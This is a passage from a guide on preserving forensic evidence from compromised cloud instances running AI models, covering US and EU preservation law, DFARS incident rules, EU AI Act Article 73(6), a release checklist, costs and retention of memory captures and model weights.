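US communications law is more permissive about copying than about disclosure. The Stored Communications Act bans unauthorized access to stored data but largely exempts service providers accessing data on their own service. It restricts them from giving the contents to anyone else, with exceptions such as emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. Recording live network traffic falls under the stricter wiretap law, which allows providers some monitoring to protect their own service.

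Herman and colleagues list missing contract terms among the difficulties of cloud investigations, along with doubts about whether providers are competent and trustworthy enough to collect evidence. Tenants and providers can solve part of this by agreeing in advance when the provider may pause, isolate or copy an instance, and who receives the copies.

### US preservation requests

Governments can usually demand that a provider preserve data more easily than they can demand that it hand the data over, because the provider can delete an unnecessary copy but can't take back what it has disclosed.

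In the US, section 2703(f) of title 18 requires providers of communication services and "remote computing services" to "take all necessary steps to preserve records and other evidence" in their possession when a government body asks, according to the official text on GovInfo. Remote computing services include storage and processing offered to the public, so the section covers a cloud provider but generally not a company that only rents an instance for its own work. The duty lasts 90 days, and a renewed request extends it by another 90.

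USENIX's *§ 2703(f) Requests to Preserve* explains that the request needs no court order but covers only records that already exist. It adds that the government must still meet the usual legal standards to obtain them. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, objects that copying the records interferes with people's privacy and property before investigators have a warrant, though it accepts that the fear of losing evidence can be legitimate.

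Section 2704 also lets investigators use a subpoena or court order to require a provider to make a backup copy of communications within two business days, without first telling the customer, according to CounselStack's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*. The provider must then wait at least 14 days after the government notifies the customer before releasing the copy, and longer if the customer or the provider challenges the request, according to the 2021 text on Justia.

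### EU preservation orders

Regulation 2023/1543 has applied across the EU, except in Denmark, since August 18, 2026, according to Clifford Chance's *EU e-Evidence Regulation and Directive* (2026). According to the text on EU Monitor, it lets an authority in one member state send an order directly to a service provider in another, wherever the data is. Member states keep their national powers over local providers.

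Authorities can issue these orders only in criminal proceedings or to enforce a custodial sentence of at least four months, according to EUR-Lex's *Electronic evidence in criminal proceedings*. The regulation covers storage and processing services, so it can apply to cloud providers. But the orders cover only data already stored when they arrive, according to Bird & Bird's *EU e-Evidence Package*.

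A provider that receives a preservation order must immediately preserve the data for 60 days, and the authority can extend this by 30 days. If the authority requests the data within that time, the provider must keep it for longer. The authority needs a separate production order or another legal request to obtain the data. Baker McKenzie's *European criminal law enforcement is stepping up* (2026) gives the production deadline as ten days, or eight hours in urgent cases. Fines for ignoring an order can reach 2% of worldwide annual turnover.

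Enforcement may be uneven at first. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that the Netherlands and many other member states still had significant gaps in implementation when the regulation took effect.

It is unclear whether section 2703(f) or the EU regulation covers the contents of a running instance's main memory. A provider that can't read that memory should keep the instance running in isolation, if that is safe, and ask the authority what it wants preserved.

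### US defense contractors

The US Department of Defense has a more specific rule for its contractors. A contractor that discovers a cyber incident must preserve images of all known affected systems, along with relevant monitoring and packet-capture data, for at least 90 days (DFARS 252.204-7012(e), reproduced in Aprio's *What Are the Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements for Department of Defense Contractors*). The 90 days begin when the contractor submits its incident report, which is due within 72 hours of discovery. A contractor that finds an incident on October 1 and reports it on October 4 must keep the images until at least January 2.

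*Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* applies the rule to unclassified systems that handle "covered defense information," such as controlled technical data. Contracts solely for off-the-shelf products are exempt. A contractor that keeps such information with an outside cloud provider must ensure the provider also follows the preservation rule. The clause doesn't explicitly require a memory capture, but a contractor that makes one should keep it for the same period.

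The Pentagon's *Class Deviation* (2026) moved the related contracting instructions to a new section, DFARS 240.370, and another revision followed in July. The clause itself did not change, according to JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*.

### Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act

Article 73(6) of the AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The Act uses "provider" to mean the company that develops the AI system or sells it under its own name, not the cloud provider. That company must investigate the incident. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but the article doesn't require it to wait for their approval.

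A disk snapshot wouldn't normally alter the AI system, but retraining the model would. Erasing the only copy of the system's memory could also make the causes of the incident harder to evaluate. A company should therefore inform the authorities before it retrains the model or erases that copy.

Amendments that entered into force on July 27, 2026, moved the Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 73 is in a different chapter from most of those duties, so its start date of August 2, 2026, may not have moved, but it has little practical effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply. A company with an incident before then should get legal advice rather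 than assume the delay covers it.

### What to verify before release

The team has to finish these checks before it stops the instance, not just before it terminates it:

- Every snapshot is complete, and the evidence account can open its own copy without a key from the compromised account.
- The main memory file is about the expected size, and an analysis program can list processes from it.
- The team has the model weights from every server that held part of the model, plus any adapter, custom code and settings needed to run it. If it copied GPU memory, it has the matching main memory capture.
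- Someone has opened a sample of the files copied from local disks and compared the file list with the original.
- The team has exported the outside logs, including late entries, and taken a final disk snapshot.
- The hashes in the evidence store match the custody record, and the locks are on.
- A lawyer has checked for preservation demands and duties to inform authorities.
- Nothing else depends on the instance, and the replacement machines don't use its old credentials.

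Someone who didn't collect the evidence should approve the release in writing. If a capture failed, that person should decide whether another attempt is worth the wait.

If an eight-GPU server rents for $100 an hour, keeping it idle costs $2,400 a day, or $72,000 for 30 days. Storing copies of its main memory, GPU memory and 2 TB of selected local files, about 5.6 TB in total, costs around $130 a month at 2.3 cents per gigabyte. Both prices are assumptions, so a team should use its own. Once the team has verified the copies, it has little reason to keep paying for the server. If the team is still waiting for a working capture tool, another week costs $16,800, which may be reasonable because the memory can't be recovered after the server is released.

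### How long to keep the copies

The GDPR bars organizations from keeping personal data longer than they need it, but sets no fixed period for incident evidence. A sensible default is to review each copy every 90 days and record why the team still needs it. Full memory captures should usually be deleted first because they contain the most unrelated personal data. Analysts can extract the relevant parts, record how they did so, and delete the rest when the investigation and any legal duties end. Before deleting it, they should consider whether someone may need to check their work against the full capture.

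Dangerous weights need an earlier review because each extra copy is another chance for theft. If the developer securely holds an identical copy, isn't under suspicion and agrees to preserve it, the investigators can record its hash and delete their own copy after testing. If nobody else has a copy, they should keep one offline and delete the duplicates in snapshots and memory captures where they can.

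A legal demand to preserve evidence overrides this schedule. Investigators who think keeping the weights is too dangerous should ask the authority or court whether hashes and test results would be enough, and should not delete anything until they have an answer.

The team can't delete a locked file from write-once storage before the lock expires. If the file has its own encryption key, the team can destroy the key instead, which leaves the file in place but unreadable. Destroying a key should require two people and a waiting period.
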